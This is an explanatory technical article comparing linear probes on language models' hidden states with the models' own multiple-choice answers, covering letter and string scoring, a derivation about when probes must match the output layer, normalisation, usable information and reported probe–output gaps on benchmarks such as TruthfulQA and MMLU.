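# Linear probes and a language model's own answers: what the hidden state holds beyond the output, and what instruction tuning changes

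## What are a linear probe and a model's own answer, and how are they compared?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. A large language model's own answer is the reply it gives to a question. A probe gives a second answer, which it reads from the vectors the model computes on the way to that reply. Most comparisons use multiple-choice tests, because the probe and the model then choose from the same short list of options. On some tests the probe picks the right option more often than the model does, and on others less often.

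### How a model answers a four-option question

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of test prompts, contains a typical multiple-choice question about the form in which silicon most often occurs in nature. The options are (A) metallic element, (B) sulfide, (C) fluoride and (D) oxide, and the correct one is D. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model has to supply what comes next.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. In Llama 3 70B, which *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) used in its experiments, each vector has 8,192 entries.

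These vectors pass through a stack of layers, also called transformer blocks. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative, has 32 of them. Inside a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

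hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

so that each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives. Attention reaches only backwards in the text, which means that only the last token's hidden states can draw on the entire prompt.

To choose the next token, the model uses only the vector at the last position after the last layer. A normalisation step rescales this vector to give the final hidden state, h. (*SpliTEE* (2026) instead uses "last hidden state" for the vector just before normalisation.) The output layer multiplies h by a fixed matrix that has one row, w, for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product w · h is that token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits for A, B, C and D were 2, 1, 1 and 4, softmax over those four letters would give D about 81%, A about 11%, and B and C about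 4% each. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

In greedy decoding, the model repeatedly appends the highest-scoring token to the text, and the result is the greedy answer. The output layer is one matrix followed by a softmax, so it is itself a linear classifier whose classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

### Base models, instruction tuning and chat templates

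Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a prompt as a document might. Instruction tuning then trains it further on specially formatted examples of requests and good replies. Many developers also add reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Keller and Eisenmann describe it, human raters label the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more frequent.

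An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a fixed frame of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template affects probing because it can change the last token of the input. The silicon prompt on its own ends with the colon after "Answer", but inside a template the last token may be a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model uses the hidden state at that marker to predict the start of its reply, which need not be a letter.

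Researchers disagree about when to use the chat template. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge left it out for multiple-choice items, because they scored each option as a continuation of the prompt, but used it to measure refusals, because a refusal belongs to the assistant's turn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave base and instruction-tuned models identical prompts. Because this might have been unfair to the tuned models, a follow-up gave 21 of them questions in their own templates.

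### Three ways to take the model's answer

**Letter scoring** compares only the logits of the option letters at the first token of the answer. For the silicon question, it picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit after "Answer:". Greedy decoding differs only in that it considers the whole vocabulary. If the top token is "Sure", letter scoring still returns the highest-scoring of the four letters, even though greedy decoding would output "Sure".

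Under this rule, the experimenter must still choose whether to score the letter with or without a space in front. In the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423, and each has its own logit. An experimenter can end the prompt with the space and score the bare letter, or end it at the colon and score the letter with its space. *Mind the Gap* compared the two on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% with the bare letter and 63.9% with the spaced one. For Qwen 2.5 72B on another test, HellaSwag, the difference was more than 11 points. The choice also determines whether the last prompt token is the colon or the space, so a probe on the last token reads a different vector in each case.

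**String scoring** uses the full text of each option. The model's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, which becomes a sum in logarithms:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Every extra token lowers this sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe two common corrections. One divides the sum by the number of characters in the option. The other subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely anywhere. In cloze scoring, a form of string scoring, the prompt does not list the options, so the model scores "Oxide" without having seen "Sulfide". A four-way probe at the end of such a prompt could not identify the correct letter, because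 the hidden state there cannot reflect which letter goes with which option. Comparing probes with string scores therefore requires a prompt that lists the options.

Letter scoring and string scoring can give opposite results on the same questions. Abbas and colleagues measured how compressing a small model's weights to 4 bits changes its accuracy. On 2,000 items, compressing SmolLM2-1.7B raised its accuracy by 9.8 points under length-normalised string scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. All eight of their models have fewer than two billion parameters, and models of that size often handle lettered options badly. Qian and colleagues found that cloze scoring was more informative for small base models and that lettered questions became more competitive as models grew.

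**The text answer** is the option the model states in an ordinary written reply. A person or a second program then has to extract the option from the text. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this made little sense before instruction tuning became common, because base models followed instructions so poorly that their completions were hard to interpret, and ranking the options by probability was the practical solution. For closed models, the text answer is often the only one available. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open-weight models by string probability but had to use generated text for closed ones, because outsiders cannot see their logits. Their hidden states are also inaccessible, so the probing literature deals almost entirely with open-weight models.

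*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared letter scores with text answers in six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by letter. For Mixtral 8x7B, a stronger model, they differed on 9.0%, and accuracy was only 0.4 points lower by letter. These models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the same mismatch can arise in any model that opens with "Sure" or a refusal, because it has not yet reached its answer at the first token. Reading the text can also produce errors. On survey questions, simple string matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of replies, while a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained for the purpose identified it in 99%.

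The answer position is the token position from which the model produces the token that settles its answer. With letter scoring, this is the last token of the prompt. If the model writes "My answer is C", it is the word "is". If the model reasons at length before replying, the answer position may be thousands of tokens after the prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt reads a hidden state from before any of the reasoning.

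### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once without disturbing what they measure. At each layer they trained a classifier of the form

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector from that layer, W is a matrix with one row per class, b is a vector with one entry per class, and p holds the predicted probabilities. In ResNet-50, a network for labelling photographs, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio stressed that deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones. What grows with depth is the share of it that a linear classifier can use. The same reading applies to language models: a probe's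 accuracy measures how much of the answer is linearly readable at one place.

For a four-option question, W has four rows. Training adjusts W and b so that the probe gives high probability to the right label on a set of example questions, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The training problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. Overfitting is a greater danger, because a classifier with more adjustable numbers than training examples can partly memorize them. With hidden states of 8,192 entries, a four-way probe has 32,772 adjustable numbers, while LogiQA, one of the tests that Chételat and colleagues used, supplied 12,567 training questions. Only the probe's accuracy on questions it has never seen therefore matters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trained probes on 90% of a science test called ARC-Easy and tested them on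 the remaining 10%.

An experimenter must also decide which layer to read. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained separate probes at every layer and selected one using a validation set, kept apart from the training and test data. Selecting the layer by test score would favour the probe, because the best of 32 noisy scores is usually too high. A layer selected on validation data may still lie well before the end of the network. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Park and colleagues plot results on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA from a probe at layer 19. Even if that probe outscored the model's own answers, the same information might not be readable at the final hidden state.

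Token position matters in the same way. Park and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* also placed probes on the options, to test whether a probe can already distinguish a correct option from the incorrect ones while the model is processing the list.

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, reads intermediate layers without any training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network, normalises it and passes it straight to the output layer, skipping the remaining layers. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and a shift to the hidden state, both trained to reproduce the model's final output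 distribution without using correct answers. If the logit lens finds nothing at layer 15, a trained probe might still find something there, because the logit lens only tests whether the output layer can decode that layer directly.

The phrase "penultimate representation" is ambiguous. If the output layer counts as the last stage of the network, the phrase means the final hidden state, the vector that the output layer multiplies. If only transformer blocks count, it means the output of the second-to-last block, which is layer 31 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. *ReverseEOL* (2026), a study of how to turn sentences into vectors for comparing their meanings, uses the phrase in the second sense, and found that this block was at or near the best place to read and that the last block was consistently worse. The distinction matters a lot for probing, because the final hidden state is only a single matrix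 away from the logits, while the second-to-last block's output must first pass through another whole block, whose attention and non-linear steps can bring out information or discard it.

### What the probe predicts, and what counts as a match

The labels on the training examples determine what a probe's accuracy measures. Park and colleagues train two probes on the same hidden states. Their knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and their prediction probe learns to predict the option the model chooses. If the model answers "sulfide" to the silicon question, the label is D for the knowledge probe and B for the prediction probe.

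Other probes are trained on a yes-or-no label for whether an answer is right. Researchers use them to forecast whether a model will get a question right, or to judge an answer already given. *LUMOS* (2026) judges given answers. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer and reads the hidden state at the end of each question-answer pair. Forecasts of success are only indirectly relevant to the comparison between probe and model, because a probe may detect that the model is about to get the silicon question wrong without indicating that the right option is oxide.

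A prediction probe tests how well the model's choices can be reproduced from its hidden state. It is scored by how often it picks the same option as the model, including when the model is wrong. A knowledge probe tests whether the correct answer can be read from the hidden state at least as accurately as the model gives it. The measure is the probe–output gap, which is the knowledge probe's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same questions. A perfect prediction probe would have exactly the model's accuracy, so it could not show whether a better answer was available.

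Comparing a probe with a model's own answer is most direct when both use the same token position and the same set of options. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does this in a test of whether a model can report which of nine sentences was injected into its hidden states. A nine-way probe reads a hidden state at the last prompt token, and the model's answer is whichever of nine labels scores highest at that token. The probe's accuracy is measured on trials that were not used to train it. The two still differ in that the probe reads an intermediate layer, while the model's answer also depends on the later layers.

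A probe and a model can have similar accuracy but often choose different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Park and colleagues converted to four-option multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 47.8% and the knowledge probe scored 50.3%, but the two picked the same option on only 60.3% of the questions.

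## Must a linear probe on the final hidden state be able to match the model's answer?

The best linear probe must be at least as accurate as the model if the experimenter takes the model's answer by letter scoring and the probe reads the final hidden state at the answer position. This is because the model's way of choosing a letter is then itself a linear probe. But training on a few thousand questions may not find a probe that accurate.

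### The model's rule as a linear probe

Let h be the final hidden state at the answer position, and let w_A, w_B, w_C and w_D be the rows of the output layer that belong to the four option letters. Letter scoring picks the option a with the largest value of

w_a · h

A linear probe picks the option with the largest value of

v_a · h + b_a

where each vector v_a and each number b_a can take any value. If v_a = w_a and b_a = 0 for all four options, the probe and the model choose the same letter on every question, including the ones the model gets wrong. This makes it a perfect prediction probe, with exactly the model's accuracy. Since it is one member of the family of linear probes, the most accurate member scores at least as high. For the best possible probe, the probe–output gap is therefore never negative.

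The gap can be positive, as an example with two options and two-entry states shows. The model's rows are w_A = (2, 0) and w_B = (0, 1), and the probe's rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| State h | Correct option | Model's logits (A, B) | Model's choice | Probe's scores (A, B) | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | B | 2, 3 | B | 1, 3 | B |
| (1, 1.5) | B | 2, 1.5 | A | 1, 1.5 | B |
| (2, 1) | A | 4, 1 | A | 2, 1 | A |
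| (1.5, 1) | A | 3, 1 | A | 1.5, 1 | A |

The model gets three of the four questions right and the probe gets all four. The model answers B only when the second entry is more than twice the first, which is too high a threshold for these questions. The second entry is at least 1.5 times the first when B is correct and at most two-thirds of the first when A is correct, so any threshold between those two ratios would separate the two cases.

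A real model's threshold can easily be wrong for a particular test, because pretraining fits the row for "A" to every text in which that token might come next, including ordinary sentences that begin with "A". The probe's rows only have to fit one set of questions.

Subtracting 1 from every A logit would also correct the model in this example. This is a weaker kind of probe, which takes the logits as input instead of the hidden state. Chételat and colleagues trained both kinds. For four options, a probe on the logits has only 20 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a probe on the hidden state. Each logit is a linear function of h, so every linear rule on the logits is also a linear rule on h. The best linear rule on h is therefore at least as accurate as the best linear rule on the logits, which is at least as accurate as the model's own rule. Chételat and colleagues apply the same reasoning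 to a small neural network that takes in the hidden states from every layer. With one setting of its parameters, this network uses only the last layer and applies the model's own normalisation and output matrix, which reproduces the model's predictions.

### Before and after the normalisation step

The derivation uses h, the vector after normalisation. Some experimenters instead probe x, the last layer's output before normalisation. Whether the guarantee also holds for x depends on the kind of normalisation.

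Most current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. It computes

h = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

where d is the number of entries, g is a vector of gains that stays fixed after training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The logit of option a is then

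w_a · h = (g ⊙ w_a) · x / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is positive and the same for all four options, so dividing by it does not change which option scores highest. A probe on x with rows g ⊙ w_a therefore makes the same choices as the model.

The probe on x will give different probabilities, however. If all the gains are 1 and x is (1, 3), RMS(x) is about 2.24, and the normalised logits are 0.89 and 1.34, while the probe on x gives 2 and 3. Both favour B, but softmax gives B 61% from the normalised logits and 73% from the probe on x. Although both probes can match the model's answer, the best probe on x may also differ from the best probe on h. An offset b_a that helps on h would have to scale with RMS(x) to have the same effect on x.

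LayerNorm adds two operations:

h = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, and β is a shift that the model learns in training. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that subtracting the mean removes the part of x that points along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). This step is linear, so a probe's rows can absorb it.

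The learned shift can prevent a linear probe on x, the state before normalisation, from matching the model's answer. The shift adds a fixed amount, w_a · β, to each option's logit. Multiplying all the logits by σ keeps their order but turns this amount into σ(w_a · β), which varies from question to question because σ does. A probe's offset b_a is the same for every question, so it cannot reproduce this term. In the space of x, the model's boundary between two options is the curved surface of a cone, while a linear probe's boundary is flat. The two agree only if the shift adds the same amount to both options. For a probe on the state after normalisation, the shift is already part of h, so the original derivation applies unchanged.

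This exception mainly affects older models. Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the Pythia models use LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds Mistral and Qwen to the RMSNorm group.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies to the best possible probe. A trained probe may overfit, and trained probes do sometimes score below the model. A linear classifier with 8,192 inputs and an offset can fit any two-way labelling of up to 8,193 questions, even a random one, unless the hidden states happen to line up in some special way. The model's letter rows do not depend on the probe's training sample, so they cannot overfit it.

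More data would reduce this problem, but it would not remove a second one. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the probability p that the probe gives to the correct option, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy need not be the most accurate. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give a construction in which the two come apart almost completely. Suppose that the state is a single number and that there are 100 questions with two options:

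- 45 questions with correct answer A have state 0.1.
- 45 questions with correct answer B have state −0.1.
- 5 questions with correct answer A have state −1.
- 5 questions with correct answer B have state 1.

The rule "answer A if the number is positive" gets 90 questions right. Logistic regression, which is cross-entropy training for two options, learns the opposite rule and gets 10 right. Changing the classifier's slope moves the score of each distant question ten times as far as that of each near one. The ten distant questions therefore have a combined weight of 10 × 1 = 10, against 90 × 0.1 = 9 for the ninety near ones, so the distant questions determine the sign of the slope. A model that used the first rule would score 80 points higher than this probe, even though the probe had found the exact minimum of its training loss.

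Ben-David and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any convex loss. Their construction is a worst case, and there is no reason to expect hidden states to resemble it. The conflict disappears when some linear rule classifies every question correctly. Such a rule nearly always exists for a small training set of high-dimensional states, so overfitting is usually the more serious worry in that case.

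The guarantee can also fail when the test questions differ from the training questions, because the best probe for one set may be a poor one for the other. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, trained a probe on Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether the conclusion of a small logic puzzle was true, false or unknown. The probe scored 97.2% on new puzzles of the same kind and 83.0% on puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary. The model's own logits for the three labels, taken from the same hidden state, scored 57.3% and 57.4%. The probe stayed ahead, but its accuracy fell by 14 points while that of the logits barely changed. If its initial lead had been smaller than that, the probe would have ended up behind.

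A new prompt can reduce a probe's accuracy more than new vocabulary does. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the prompt they were trained with, and between 0.16 and 0.73 when the prompt had been adapted to the task. Padding of the same length, with no useful content, lowered the scores in a similar way. A fair comparison between probe and model therefore requires training and testing the probe with the same prompt.

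The layer and position being probed also matter. Attention and non-linear steps lie between an earlier layer and the output, so the model's rule is no longer a linear function of the probed vector. On TruthfulQA, the prediction probes that Park and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predicted the model's choice poorly in the earlier layers, and their accuracy rose sharply in later ones. Across their tests, the selected prediction probes often exceeded 90% accuracy, short of the perfect agreement that the output layer's own rows would achieve at the final hidden state. A knowledge probe at an earlier layer may still beat the model, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

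String scoring is another case where a probe on h may not match the model's answer. The log-probability of an option's first token comes from h, but that of the second token comes from a new hidden state, which the model computes after reading the first. The options "sodium chloride" and "sodium nitrate", for example, may share a first token, so the model separates them only later. A probe on h has no access to that later computation, so the model could outscore it. Scoring the extra tokens can also reduce the model's accuracy. For the 9B model in Yan and colleagues' study, scoring the whole answer string, including a closing tag, lowered accuracy from about 57% to 33.3%, which is chance for three labels.

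When the model gives a text answer that names a letter, the derivation holds at the answer position, which may come well after the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning for an output format can therefore prevent the best possible linear probe from recovering an answer only through one of these exceptions, such as by moving the answer to a later token.

The scoring method can have the same effect. Suppose the experimenter accepts each option's letter with or without a space in front, and scores the option by the higher of the two logits. Each option then has two rows. The higher of two linear scores is not a linear score, so a probe with one row per option is no longer guaranteed to reproduce the model's choices.

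### What information theory leaves out

Information theory gives a more general reason to expect the hidden state to hold at least as much as the answer. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures by how many bits, on average, knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If the four letters are correct equally often, complete knowledge of the correct option is worth 2 bits. The model computes its letter from h and nothing else, and in that situation the data-processing inequality holds:

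I(model's letter; correct option) ≤ I(h; correct option)

In the two-option example, the four states determine the correct option, so they carry the full 1 bit needed to identify it. The output layer loses more than two-thirds of this information. The model's letters carry only 0.31 bits, because an answer of A leaves some doubt about whether A is correct.

The inequality is far weaker in practice than the guarantee for probes, because it places no limit on how complicated the function applied to h may be. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the inequality rules out. The paper proves that in a standard transformer with randomly chosen starting weights, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. Billions of comparisons on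 six language models found no two prompts with the same state.

If each question on a test has one correct option, a state that identifies the prompt also identifies that option. The mutual information between the state and the correct option is then as high as it can be, even in an untrained model. It is the same whether the model has computed the answer or only kept a scrambled copy of the question. Alain and Bengio made a similar point by comparing a picture of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of a file's raw numbers. The hex dump contained more information, but a person would need the picture to recognise the lion in time to escape.

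Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced mutual information with a measure that takes the reader into account. Their main example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation one could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense it carries as much information as the plain text, yet for any realistic reader it is almost useless. To define usable information, they first fix a family V of prediction rules that the reader may use. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any rule f in the family can reach:

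H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[X](Y) over all f in V

where f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the true Y after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for rules that see nothing and can only use how common each value of Y is. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The family V must also allow the reader to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing X can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for usable information, which explains why Alain and Bengio saw probe accuracy rise with depth.

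For a linear probe, V is the set of all rules softmax(Wh + b). Setting W to zero makes the probe ignore h, so the extra condition holds. If the four letters are correct equally often and the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.8 bits, the linearly usable information is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 bits.

The argument from the start of the section also applies to this measure. The model's own probabilities for the four letters come from one member of V, so the lowest loss in the family cannot be higher than the model's. In the two-option example, the model's probabilities have an average loss of 0.53 bits, which leaves 0.47 bits of usable information. A probe with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) classifies all four questions correctly, and scaling up its rows brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the linearly usable information is the full 1 bit. With enough data, cross-entropy training therefore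 guarantees that the probe will match the model in loss, but not in accuracy.

The hidden state can also contain all the information about the answer in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose that h has two entries, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and that A is correct when the signs agree and B when they differ. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest loss gives both options 50% every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. The model's output layer also reads the final hidden state linearly, so no choice of letter rows would let it answer all four cases correctly.

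Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, prefer the ordinary definition of information. They use a probe's loss to give a lower bound on mutual information, and the bound from a linear probe is loose because the probe is limited. Both readings are mathematically sound, but usable information is more helpful for comparing probes with model answers, because the mutual information is already at its maximum and we still need to know how much of it a linear output layer could use.

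It still has to be estimated from a sample. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the error, one part of which is

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where N is the number of examples, the log-probabilities lie between −B and B, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For the 12,567 training questions of LogiQA, with B = 5 and 90% confidence, this part alone comes to about 0.3 bits out of a possible 2. The other part grows with the flexibility of the family. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but they show why a small difference between a probe and a model means little without a large set of questions.

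### Why the softmax bottleneck does not bind for four options

Yan and colleagues mention the softmax bottleneck as one possible reason why a model's output loses an answer that its hidden state holds. Yang, Dai and colleagues identified this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). A model's logits form a table with one row for every context and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the dot product of two vectors with d entries, so the table's rank is at most d, meaning that all its rows are combinations of at most d basic patterns. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. In Llama 3 70B, d is 8,192 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the limit could matter for the vocabulary as a whole.

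With four letters, the table has only four columns. Adding the same number to all four logits changes none of the probabilities, so only three differences matter, and three dimensions are enough to produce any combination of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) shows that in two dimensions and without offsets, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four options can occur, and an option whose vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three can never come first. A state with thousands of entries avoids these limits unless the four letter vectors happen to lie in a single plane. Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that could never come first. They found none in the language models and a few, mostly rare and noisy ones, in 13 of the translation models.

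A probe for four options also has only four rows and reads the same vector, so if rank limited the model's letter scores, it would limit the probe equally. In Yan and colleagues' logic puzzles, the probe far outscored the label logits at the same position. The more likely cause of the gap is that the output layer's rows point in the wrong directions for the task.

The bottleneck might still contribute to that indirectly, through training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, confirm that even two dimensions are enough to rank the right token first, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But during training, the signal that corrects the hidden states passes backwards through the output layer, and they found that 95–99% of its size is lost there in models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3. This makes it harder for training to align hidden states with output rows, even though four rows could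 express the answer.

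## On multiple-choice tests, when do probes score higher than the model?

Linear probes beat the model by a wide margin on some tests of truthfulness and social bias, by a few points on tests of reasoning, and by almost nothing on most tests of factual knowledge. The main evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who compared probes with two instruction-tuned models on eleven sets of questions. Part of the probes' lead may come from what they learn about each test from its training labels, rather than from knowledge the model fails to use.

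### Results on eleven tests

Park and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "The correct answer is (", so the model only had to supply the option's symbol. They trained both kinds of probe on the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model answers.

They also took two precautions against position bias, a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. They showed each question with its options in several orders, so that the correct answer appeared in each position equally often. They then tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly over the options. A probe is therefore unlikely to outscore the model just by correcting a preference for the first option.

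GSM8K and two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), one mostly about logic and one mostly about language, measure reasoning. PubMedQA covers the findings of medical papers, ARC-Challenge covers difficult school science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. BBQ tests for social stereotypes. The table gives the probe–output gap in percentage points, and agreement as the percentage of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model pick the same option.

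| Test | Options | Qwen accuracy | Qwen gap | Qwen agreement | Llama accuracy | Llama gap | Llama agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 4 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| BBH, language | 4 | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 4 | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 4 | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
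| MMLU, science | 4 | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ, age | 3 | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
| BBQ, religion | 3 | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |

Knowledge probes scored higher than the models in 18 of Park and colleagues' 22 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in two. This is less consistent than their statement that the probes consistently outperform the models. Eight of the 22 gaps are within 0.6 points of zero, all on ARC-Challenge, PubMedQA and the science and social science parts of MMLU. Gaps this small mean little, especially because each test set repeats the same question several times with its options reordered, so it has fewer independent questions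 than rows.

The gaps on TruthfulQA are far too large to be noise. Qwen and its probe chose different options on 38.2% of the questions, and the probe's accuracy was 21.3 points higher. The probe was therefore right where Qwen was wrong on at least 21.3% of the questions, and wrong where Qwen was right on at most 8.5%. When Park and colleagues redrew the wrong options ten times, Llama's own accuracy on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

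### Agreement and divergence

Park and colleagues report two measures besides accuracy. Agreement compares only the top choices. Divergence also takes confidence into account. If the model gives option i the probability p_M(i) and the knowledge probe gives it p_K(i), the divergence on one question is

KL(p_M ‖ p_K) = Σ p_M(i) · log(p_M(i) / p_K(i))

summed over the options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Park and colleagues point out that its average is comparable only between tests with the same number of options.

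Divergence can be high even when the model and the probe agree. Suppose the model gives the first of three options 99% and the others 0.5% each, while the probe gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both rank the first option highest, but the divergence is about 0.46 (using natural logarithms). Qwen's results on ARC-Challenge are similar, with 98.5% agreement and an average divergence of 0.55. For Llama, divergence was lower on the algorithmic BBH tasks than on the science part of MMLU (0.23 against 0.32), even though agreement was 29 points lower. Agreement is therefore the better guide to whether a probe and a model give different answers.

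### Larger models

On TruthfulQA, the gap between probe and model shrinks as models grow. Park and colleagues measured 22.2 points for Qwen3 4B, 14.2 for Qwen3 14B and 9.6 for Qwen3 32B. They suggest that small models may encode knowledge they can't use. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, could cause this. But it can't be the only cause, because the gap was 28.8 points for Mistral 7B, which Park and colleagues class as non-distilled.

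The gap shrinks partly because a better model leaves fewer errors to correct. Qwen3 4B got 43.5% of the questions wrong, and its probe got 21.3% wrong. For Qwen3 32B, the error rates were 20.5% and 10.9%. In all six models that Park and colleagues tested, the probe made roughly half as many errors as the model, so its relative advantage hardly changed with size.

### The layer behind each result

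These results do not directly test the final hidden state, because the layer that did best on validation data was usually not the last. Qwen has 28 layers, and the plotted results come from layer 19 for TruthfulQA, 23 for MMLU science, 24 for ARC-Challenge and 27 for GSM8K.

A gap at layer 19 could arise in two ways. The later layers might discard the information or change it into a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the information might still be present in the final hidden state, but the output layer's rows don't extract it. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe's accuracy rises steadily and then levels off in the higher layers, so at least most of the information seems to remain until late in the network.

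The prediction probes also show how far the selected layers are from the output. Their accuracy often exceeded 90%, but their directions differed from those of the output layer's rows for the option symbols. Park and colleagues measured an average angle of about 65–70° between the two sets of directions. Identical directions would give 0°, and random ones nearly 90°.

They made the same comparison between the knowledge and prediction probes. On TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the algorithmic BBH tasks, the angle between them was 60–80° in the middle layers and approached 90° in later ones. Across eight tests, larger angles were associated with lower agreement. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the latter was not statistically significant. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues call this separation the "structural driver" of the gap.

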